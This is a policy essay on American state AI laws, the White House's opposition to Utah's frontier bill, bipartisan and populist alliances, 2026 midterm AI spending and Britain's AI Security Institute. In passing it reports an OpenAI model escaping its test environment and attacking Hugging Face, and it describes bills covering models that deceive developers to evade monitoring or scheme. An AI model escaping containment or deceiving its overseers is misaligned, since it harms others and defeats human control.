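Tennessee already treated a person's name and likeness as their property. The ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee signed in March 2024, added the voice, including AI imitations of it. If someone copies a singer's voice without permission, the singer can sue that person and anyone who supplies a tool built mainly to make such copies. A record company that has the singer under exclusive contract can sue them too. The legislature passed the act unanimously, which is not very surprising given the state's large music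 industry.

The same month, Utah became the first state to enact a law specifically on generative AI, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). If a customer asks, a business must say whether they are dealing with a machine, and licensed professionals such as doctors must sometimes disclose this without being asked. The state can fine violators up to $2,500. Utah also set up an Office of AI Policy, which studies where rules are needed and lets companies test new products under customized oversight (Banta, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, 2026). In March 2026, Governor Spencer Cox signed a law on fake intimate images. The bill's sponsor, who worked on it with the AI office and industry, said it would require large platforms to get consent from the person depicted and to disclose how an image had been altered (Cabrera, *As White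 House blocks Utah AI bill*, 2026).

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, is broader. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas or whose products Texans use. State agencies must tell people when they are interacting with AI, and may not use it for "social scoring", which means rating people by their behavior and treating them unfairly because of the score. Companies may not build or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.

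The Texas law requires proof of intent to discriminate, so if a company's hiring model rejects more women than men, the difference in results is not enough by itself to show a violation. The law is considerably easier on businesses than an earlier bill in the Texas Legislature, which defined algorithmic discrimination by what an AI system does once deployed. Only the attorney general can sue under the enacted law, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Fines run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

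The Texas act would do little about a dangerous frontier model. The attorney general can't seek a fine over a system that nobody has deployed, and the act requires intent, which a developer that loses control of a model rarely has. For both reasons, the act seems not to cover incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

Florida's Republicans could not agree on an AI law. Governor Ron DeSantis, who warned of an "age of darkness and deceit", wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls on companion chatbots, disclosure rules, limits on the use of people's likenesses and restrictions on government contracts with some AI vendors (FSU Law, *AI Governance*). The state Senate passed it 35 to 2 in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*). After the House let it die, DeSantis called a special session and the Senate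 passed a new version 37 to 1 (Costeines 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*).

The House speaker, Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to hold a vote. He said that nobody had filed a bill before the session began (Mitchell 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*) and argued that the federal government should set AI policy (WPTV, *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*). But the two chambers were on such bad terms that they had barely begun to negotiate the state budget, according to States Newsroom, so the bill's failure is weaker evidence of Republican views on AI than it seems.

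| Subject | Measure | Who must comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and likeness | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Anyone who copies a voice or likeness without permission, and suppliers of tools built for it | Law since 2024 |
| Fraud and likeness | Utah's law on fake intimate images | Large platforms | Law since 2026 |
| Consumer disclosure | Utah's generative AI law | Businesses and licensed professionals | Law since 2024 |
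| Consumer disclosure and children | Florida's AI Bill of Rights | Chatbot companies and some AI vendors | Failed twice in 2026 |
| Government use and intentional harm | Texas's AI governance act | State agencies, AI developers and companies that deploy AI | Law since 2026 |
| Frontier risk | Utah's AI Transparency Act | Frontier developers | Failed in 2026 |

The only measure in the table aimed at catastrophic risk did not pass. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" act partly addresses such risk by requiring operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, but its main purpose is to limit the state's power to restrict computing.

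### Utah's frontier bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, introduced the AI Transparency Act, HB 286, in January 2026. The bill would have covered developers that train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties would have fallen on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required those large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covered only harm from a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The plan would have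 had to explain how the company used outside evaluators and protected its models from theft. It would also have had to cover models that the company used only internally, which the Texas act and the chatbot laws do not address.

To address loss of control, the bill would have required developers to report any model that deceived them to get around monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. It would also have required developers of popular chatbots to publish child protection plans.

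Most of this closely follows California's SB 53, a law that Democrats passed in 2025. New York's RAISE Act, another Democratic law, is similar.

| | Texas AI governance act | Utah HB 286 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Failed | In force | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Published plan for catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
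| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine per violation | $200,000, more if it continues | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines in all four laws are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and 0.015% for one that earns $20 billion. The laws would work mainly by making companies' promises and failures public.

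### The White House memo

On January 27, a Republican-led committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) endorsed HB 286 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. But on February 12, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)).

PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House set the bill aside on February 5, a week before the memo, and filed it as not passed on March 6. A second tracker, from the advocacy group Better Utah, confirms that the bill never reached the Senate. UPR, however, put the memo a few days before the House majority leader, Casey Snider, had the bill set aside, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill died in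 the Senate.

The memo therefore can't have caused the first delay, though private pressure may have. On February 15, Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. According to Axios' source, they proposed no changes that would make it acceptable. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, then said he understood the administration's concerns and would keep studying the idea. The memo is probably why the bill never returned to the floor.

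Schultz promised instead that the House would pass Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots. The House passed it 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15 (PRIA's *H.B. 438* (2026)). President Trump had exempted child safety from his campaign against state AI laws, so White House opposition may not fully explain why Utah's AI bills did badly that year.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when asked (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)). Schultz objected to a state "telling the federal government" what to do on national security. The bill partly addressed this objection by excluding lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, letting companies redact anything sensitive, and allowing Utah's AI office to accept equivalent federal reports instead. A stronger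 version of the objection, which the memo did not make, is that a small state office would have received quarterly summaries of the risks from companies' most advanced internal models, and foreign spies would want to read those summaries.

The White House got its way in the legislature, but in June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican in the state Senate primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters had plenty of other reasons to choose between the two men, but defying the administration on AI evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters.

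In September, as Trump was calling the danger a hoax, Governor Cox also asked Congress for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection (Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Both were main parts of the bill that Utah's House had shelved.

### Why conservatives disagree

The four main conservative arguments for state AI laws support quite different policies. The most common is federalism, the principle that states should govern themselves where possible. Cox said in February that regulation "should be left to the states". Federalism is about who decides, so it supports Montana's limits on regulation as much as Utah's attempt to regulate. Republicans also apply it selectively. For example, the Texas act overrides any AI rules that the state's cities might pass.

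The strongest language has come from arguments about family. Cox told a Washington audience that developing a model to compete with China was one thing, but that companies selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state" would have to deal with him. Fiefia made a similar case for HB 286, telling the House about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. This argument probably helped the bill in committee, but it kept most of the debate on chatbots rather than weapons or loss of control.

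Treating a person's voice and face as their property suits conservatives because people can enforce the right by suing, without a new regulator. This works well for a musician with an identifiable injury. Like other kinds of liability, it can't do much about a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what the developer could pay.

The argument that transfers best to frontier AI is that large technology companies can't be trusted. Fiefia's first law required social media companies to let users take their data to a rival service. Ordinary Republicans share some of this suspicion. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that in an April 2025 poll, 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, and 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats thought AI would threaten humanity's future.

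Opponents of state AI laws worry about cost, conflicting rules and China. David Sacks has repeatedly argued that a patchwork of state laws would be too burdensome for AI companies to thrive. Republican leaders in Utah accept some AI laws but oppose rules on how companies develop AI, because they think developers might leave the country for laxer laws.

The cost argument is weak against HB 286. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), pointed out that the bill created no new agency, did not regulate technical design and gave the public no right to sue. Employees punished for reporting a danger, however, could have sued. A developer that already publishes a safety plan for California could have reused most of it in Utah. Fragmentation is a fairer complaint, since a developer covered by several such laws would have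 to report the same incident to different offices on different deadlines. The problem would become more serious if states began to require incompatible tests.

As for China, HB 286 would not have stopped anyone from building AI systems. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies doubted that Sacks was sincere about national security, because Sacks had also pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the security concern was wrong.

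### Republican resistance to preemption

Many Republicans who disagree about AI rules have agreed that Congress should not take away the states' power to make them. In 2025, Trump's tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which would have denied states that regulated AI a share of $500 million in federal funding. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 of the 27 Republican governors opposed it. In a letter, the governors praised the rest of the bill and asked congressional leaders to remove "one small portion" (RGA's *Republican governors praise One Big Beautiful Bill*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium.

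Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, did not sign the letter. In his signing statement for the Texas Legislature's AI act that June, he told state agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect the state's federal funding if federal law barred state enforcement. Some Republicans might therefore drop their opposition to a ban if Congress attached enough money to it.

In December 2025 Trump tried a different method, an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order named only Colorado, so observers expected the administration to target Democratic states. The memo to Utah two months later showed that it would target Republican states too. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, Fiefia among them, signed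 a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act.

In October Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, formed a bipartisan governors' group on AI with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana, who had not signed the 2025 letter (Sloan 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Cox and Josh Stein, the Democratic governor of North Carolina, joined them in leading it. On November 22 they published principles meant partly for the incoming Congress (National Governors Association 2026, *Governors Call for AI Action*). The governors called for independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, and urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026, *'Humans must stay in control'*).

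The principles make the federal government responsible for national and international risks from AI development, and leave states to protect residents and govern how people use AI. This division is sensible because a man-made virus or a model that has escaped its developer would not stay in one state. But it means the governors are mainly defending laws on likeness, fraud and children. If Congress overrode only state rules on frontier development, the governors might not fight for a bill like HB 286, because their principles leave that subject to the federal government.

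Not all conservative commentators have welcomed the governors' claim to a role. In *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, Charles (2026) criticized them for seeking one while admitting how little they knew about the technology.

By early December Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and the incoming Democratic majorities made one less likely. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, would have barred states from imposing the kinds of duties central to HB 286.

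### Bipartisan support for different laws

In Republican-led states, AI is not yet a partisan issue. Democrats and Republicans voted together for the ELVIS Act and in the Florida Senate, and the hardest fights were among Republicans. Because of these votes, conservative politicians would have to explain their own record of regulating AI if they later called all such regulation left-wing.

But most AI laws in Republican-led states cover subjects other than catastrophic risk. California and New York, both run by Democrats, have enacted laws on catastrophic risk, while Texas, Utah, Tennessee and Florida have not. In response to the September warnings, according to Sloan, the Democratic governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia took steps to set standards for AI, while Republicans Cox and Abbott cracked down on data center development. That month 23 states also asked Congress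 to regulate AI (ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026)), but 24 states had Democratic governors at the time, so the number alone isn't evidence of Republican support.

State action has therefore kept AI regulation in general bipartisan, but not frontier safety regulation. Advocates risk having the public see safety plans and incident reports as California policies, a view Sacks has already encouraged. Tennessee's voice-cloning law doesn't correct that impression because it doesn't address frontier safety.

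A frontier AI law in one Republican state would help more politically than legally. California already requires the leading developers to publish safety plans, so a second plan for Utah would give the public little new information. But such plans would be much harder to dismiss as a Democratic project if a Republican legislature had voted to require them. Fiefia enters the Utah Senate in January 2027, and Cox has publicly asked for much of what HB 286 contained. If Fiefia tries again, the White House will have to decide whether to oppose a Republican state for requiring safety disclosures from companies that the White House itself has told to hire outside auditors.

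## Alliances with populists and anti-monopolists

Many politicians on the left distrust large technology companies as much as conservatives in Utah or Florida do, so AI safety advocates have possible allies on both sides. Some are populists, who present politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a powerful elite, in this case the technology companies. Others are anti-monopolists, who see the concentrated power of large companies as the main problem and antitrust law as a main remedy. Neither group mainly aims to prevent an AI catastrophe, so working with them has drawbacks as well as benefits.

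### What each faction wants

Gage counts six factions in AI politics, one of which is AI safety itself. The table uses a simpler division.

| Faction | Examples | Main aims | Overlap with AI safety | Conflict with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Big Tech conservatives | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Ron DeSantis | Protect workers, children and families from technology companies | Testing before release; state power to regulate | Distrust of international agreements |
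| Progressive anti-monopolists and left populists | Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren | Weaken the largest companies; protect jobs; limit data centers | Independent oversight; a pause on advanced development | Distrust of deals between companies; more competitors |
| Pro-industry right | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Ted Cruz | Build AI quickly under light federal rules that override state laws | Some national standards | Opposition to most binding rules |
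| Establishment figures in both parties | John Thune, Amy Klobuchar | Pass limited rules that most members can accept | Testing and incident reports | Willingness to trade away stronger rules |

Left populists and AI safety researchers often disagree about what the danger is. Gage describes the populists as believing that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. If the populists are right, breaking up the companies or putting them under public control would solve much of the problem. Many AI safety researchers fear that nobody will be able to control a sufficiently advanced model, whoever owns it. In that case, splitting one leading developer into four could make things worse, because each would have three new rivals to race.

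Antitrust law is another source of conflict. It generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit production, so AI companies that wanted to slow down together might need an exemption. Warren, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise to break up the largest technology companies, would have good reason to distrust such a deal. A law that slowed every developer would avoid this problem, because the government would set the limit.

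Anti-Big Tech conservatives are easier to work with on testing than on diplomacy. Bannon has asked Trump to require government approval of the most powerful models, but most Republican voters would rather the United States made its AI rules alone.

### How an ally changes an issue

Allies bring votes, but they usually have demands too. A senator close to the unions might support an AI testing bill only if it also limits layoffs, and that provision could lose the vote of a senator close to business. AI safety also takes on some of its allies' reputations. Bannon's support may make Republicans like it more, while Sanders's may lead them to dismiss it as socialist. Opponents can then attack the ally instead of answering the argument.

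How an alliance affects each party's support depends on which allies advocates choose. Suppose the next Senate has 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, and 40 of the Democrats and 6 of the Republicans would support a testing bill if its advocates had no allies. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Alliance | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Total | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
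| None | 40 | 6 | 46 | 58 points |
| With left populists only | 52 | 2 | 54 | 88 points |
| With a separate faction in each party | 48 | 14 | 62 | 54 points |
| With outsiders in both parties, against both sets of leaders | 25 | 15 | 40 | 11 points |

If advocates ally only with left populists, the bill gains votes but loses most of its few Republican supporters, so it still falls short of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. Working separately with a faction in each party gets the bill past 60 votes. These alliances are also the hardest to maintain, because advocates have to give each faction a reason to join that won't alienate the other.

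The outsider alliance has by far the smallest party gap and the fewest votes. It replaces the division between left and right with one between outsiders and party leaders, who control what reaches the floor. The House divided this way in July 2013 over an amendment to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The White House and the leaders of both parties opposed the amendment. It won votes from 111 Democrats and 94 Republicans but failed 217 to 205. Congress ended the program two years later, with White House support. An outsider alliance can therefore show leaders that an issue has support, but it may be unable to pass anything until some of them change sides.

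### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have the best-known partnership of this kind on AI. In September 2025 they introduced a bill to test advanced models, even as the White House warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025)).

Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about the same threshold as Utah's failed bill. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, their training data or the model itself. A company that refused, or released a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. Over a year, that minimum would total $365 million, or 1.8% of annual revenue for a developer that takes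 in $20 billion. The highest fine in Utah's bill was $3 million per violation.

The bill is less strict than its fines make it seem, because it sets no standard that a model must pass. The department would report the risks it found to the developer, but it couldn't block a model for doing badly. The ban on release doesn't apply to a model a company uses only internally, though the department could still demand information about it. Stronger measures would need another law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

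The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" shows how an alliance adds demands. It includes loss of control, scheming by a model and use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The quoted items give populists and anti-monopolists a reason to support the bill, but they would be hard to test for. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model hides its abilities, but not whether it will erode healthy labor markets. Opponents could also use the mention of nationalization to describe the whole bill as a government takeover.

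None of this put off AI safety advocates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned about superintelligence, and its piece *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill an "exciting step" with only a few small problems. Senator Josh Hawley's office presented the same bill as a way to "Put Americans First" while Big Tech's risks grew unchecked. So populists and safety advocates could agree on the text while giving different reasons for it.

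The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no Republican cosponsors for Hawley's bill and one Democrat, presumably Blumenthal. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the bill after the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had led the attempt to block state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce it next year under a Democratic chair, but they would still need several more Republicans.

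### The 2025 superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

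The statement was short enough for all of them to accept. It didn't specify who would enforce the ban, how governments would detect violations or what to do if China refused to join. Signers also didn't have to commit to anything on jobs, antitrust or immigration, so Bannon and Rice could keep disagreeing about everything else.

Turning the demand into a bipartisan bill was harder. When Sanders and Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence in September 2026, no Republican joined them as a lead sponsor. Bannon's signature may reassure some Republican voters, but he has no vote in Congress. The statement is therefore good evidence that people with very different politics fear superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they could pass a law together.

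### The votes on data centers

Local votes on data centers in November 2026 came closer to an alliance of outsiders in practice. Gage reports that voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures in 10 states, with nearly 20 of the measures in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures varied considerably. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions on large facilities seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

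Opposition on this scale in Ohio and Florida must have included many Republicans. It helped that voters could oppose a data center without voting for a Democrat.

Politicians are more divided on data centers than these votes suggest. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers while Democrats averaged 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). It found no such clear party pattern in members' records on AI generally. Data centers may therefore be the part of AI policy most likely to divide the parties in Congress, even though voters in both parties dislike having one nearby.

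These votes do little for AI safety directly. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer pointed out that AI companies can move a data center to another state or country (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). American regulators could find models in a foreign data center harder to inspect. A national moratorium could slow training more, but it would also stop data centers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. If voters come to see AI safety as opposition to data centers, Republicans who want the construction jobs will have a new reason to oppose testing.

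### Four campaign networks

The 2026 elections tested several kinds of alliance at once. Gage describes four networks of campaign groups that spent heavily on AI.

| Network | Main donors | What it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million from each man and from the couple) | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Won mostly safe seats; lost its main competitive races |
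| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Anthropic's researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, supported by both parties | Most of its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Employees of AI companies; unions of teachers and professors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | To make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies | All six of its targets lost |

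Leading the Future and Public First each had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Public First backed Democrats through Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through Defending Our Values, which presented two of the candidates it backed as critical to keeping the Republican majority in the House (Macias, *Two House races take center stage*, 2026). The same network was helping Democrats win seats that would end that majority. In July, Public First's nonprofit arm also announced a $15 million project to build conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

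Leading the Future had the same problem. Its Democratic arm ran an ad praising Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another ad paid for by an AI super PAC called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026). According to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026), the two networks' ads largely avoided AI. This let the networks support both parties without making AI itself a partisan issue, but the ads helped spread hostility between the parties, and voters learned little about frontier AI from them.

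Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together wanted voters to think about AI. Tomorrow Together, led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, attacked only Republicans. Guardrails Alliance also opposed some Democrats (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026), and other Democrats complained that this could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

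The largest fight was a June Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who coauthored the RAISE Act, one of the strongest state AI laws, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without gaining an opponent of regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) suggests that the race pushed the industry out of public view. Just before the general election, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

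### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals range from under $50 million to $250 million because they count different things. The largest, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes $170 million from cryptocurrency super PACs, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That is consistent with Stan's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which also comes from White's tracker.

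Gage's total of $72.3 million comes from Transformer's tracker, which counts spending reported to federal regulators by November 6. Sledge's $50.7 million covers only what the two largest networks spent on the primaries. These congressional totals exclude the super PACs' spending on state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, their executives and their investors had donated over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. Much of that money was never spent on federal races. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election, and Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that it not be used on elections.

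The trackers also disagree about which side spent more. Gage reports $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. Rouhandeh, writing a week earlier, gives $29 million for groups that favor AI and $21 million for skeptics. A week of late spending is unlikely to explain the $23 million difference between the two totals for skeptics, so Rouhandeh probably counted fewer groups. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) gives $48 million for the safety side, including individual donations, which supports the higher total. If that total is right, safety groups were not the underfunded side in 2026, and critics can more easily describe them as another wealthy interest.

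Democratic candidates also ran their own ads. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found ads on "tech accountability" in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Most of the new ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption, though some warned of AI's dangers.

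### Did AI money decide any races?

The Democratic wave makes this hard to answer. Democrats won at least seven Republican Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where the party had last won a Senate race in 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Newton thought anger about AI helped Democrats, but that voters were also punishing Republicans for high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption.

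Gage names 13 candidates whom Public First or Leading the Future backed in the general election. Sorting them by party and by network shows which of the two mattered more.

| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Backed by Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Party predicted 12 of the 13 results. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network backed a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. A voter there who wanted stronger AI rules may well have voted for the industry's candidate because he was a Democrat. The table leaves out most of the safe seats that Leading the Future won. Those wins are weak evidence of its influence, because its candidates would probably have won anyway. White makes the same point about crypto's largest super PAC, which won all 74 races where its candidate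 was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one of Public First's five Republicans to win, and even his victory is hard to credit to AI money, because the crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record, because all ten candidates they opposed lost. Their combined total of 11 defeats counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, since both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, whose defeats a Democratic wave could explain. The defeat of the one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is more interesting because a Democratic wave can't explain it, although many other things could have decided a single race. Husted lost even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out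 of the Senate, which suggests voters were unhappy enough with Republicans that advertising made little difference, whoever paid for it.

A better test would compare the targeted Republicans with similar Republicans whom neither group attacked. If the targets had lost 9 points since their last election and the others 8, the attacks might account for about 1 point. Even that estimate could be too high, because campaign groups tend to choose opponents who are already vulnerable.

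In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, which is stronger evidence that AI mattered. But voters could name several major factors, and the question did not separate data centers from other AI issues.

### What Republicans are likely to conclude

Each network drew the conclusion that suited its strategy. Leading the Future said it was committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Before the vote, it had argued that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, and its leader, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might." Neither Public First's statement nor Carson's addressed the defeat of most of the Republicans the group had backed. Guardrails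 Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, had already urged Democrats to step boldly into the space that Republican leaders had left.

Republicans have a new reason to refuse the industry's money. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. One attack ad claimed that data centers were bankrolling Graham's campaign. A Republican in a close race could reasonably decide that the money would lose more votes than it gained.

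The results give Republicans much less reason to vote for AI safety rules. Mike Rogers called for a slowdown and still lost the Michigan Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted to ban superintelligence and had Guardrails Alliance's support. Husted moved toward the skeptics by sponsoring a bill to stop data centers from raising household power bills, yet they spent more against him than against any other candidate. Attacks give politicians a reason to change position only if doing so would reduce the attacks. By late October, skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, so a Republican could fairly conclude that the groups were attacking candidates because of their party.

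Many of the Republicans who return to Congress in January will have had help from Leading the Future, and few from Public First. Leading the Future had supported more than 25 Republicans by September, and it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Members in safe seats also worry more about primaries than about general elections, and the main threat in a primary is usually an opponent backed by Trump. However, Doug Fiefia won a state primary in Utah after defying the White House on AI.

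Democrats also have less reason to compromise if AI wins them elections. Tech Oversight warned that a return to "light-touch" rules would anger the party's base and cost it votes in 2028. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer was more hopeful about cooperation, predicting that Congress would pass a frontier AI bill in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Republican senators who supported such a bill could claim some credit for AI safety before the 2028 campaign, when opponents will again try to tie them to the AI companies.

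## Continuity between governments in the United Kingdom and elsewhere

In the United Kingdom, one party set up the government's AI testing body and the other kept it, which is the kind of continuity American advocates hope for. Politicians in several British parties also say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But the country still has no law on frontier AI, so it matters exactly what the parties have agreed to.

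### An institute that outlasted its founders

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, created a frontier AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. That November he turned it into the AI Safety Institute, whose researchers test models for dangerous abilities. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute, with a budget of about £66 million a year.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute four months later while complaining about censorship. By narrowing the British institute's remit early, Labour gave a future right-wing government less to object to.

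Andy Burnham became Labour prime minister in the summer of 2026 and then broke up the technology department that ran the institute. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that members of the Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, pressed the government on what would happen to AI funding and strategy. The institute survived the breakup too. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

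Narayan also said the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep access to models before their release. It had to ask because the institute has no legal right to see the models. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will share a model or disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members.

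### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. They then considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant more delay. In November 2026 the committee found ten gaps in British AI policy, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a deployment.

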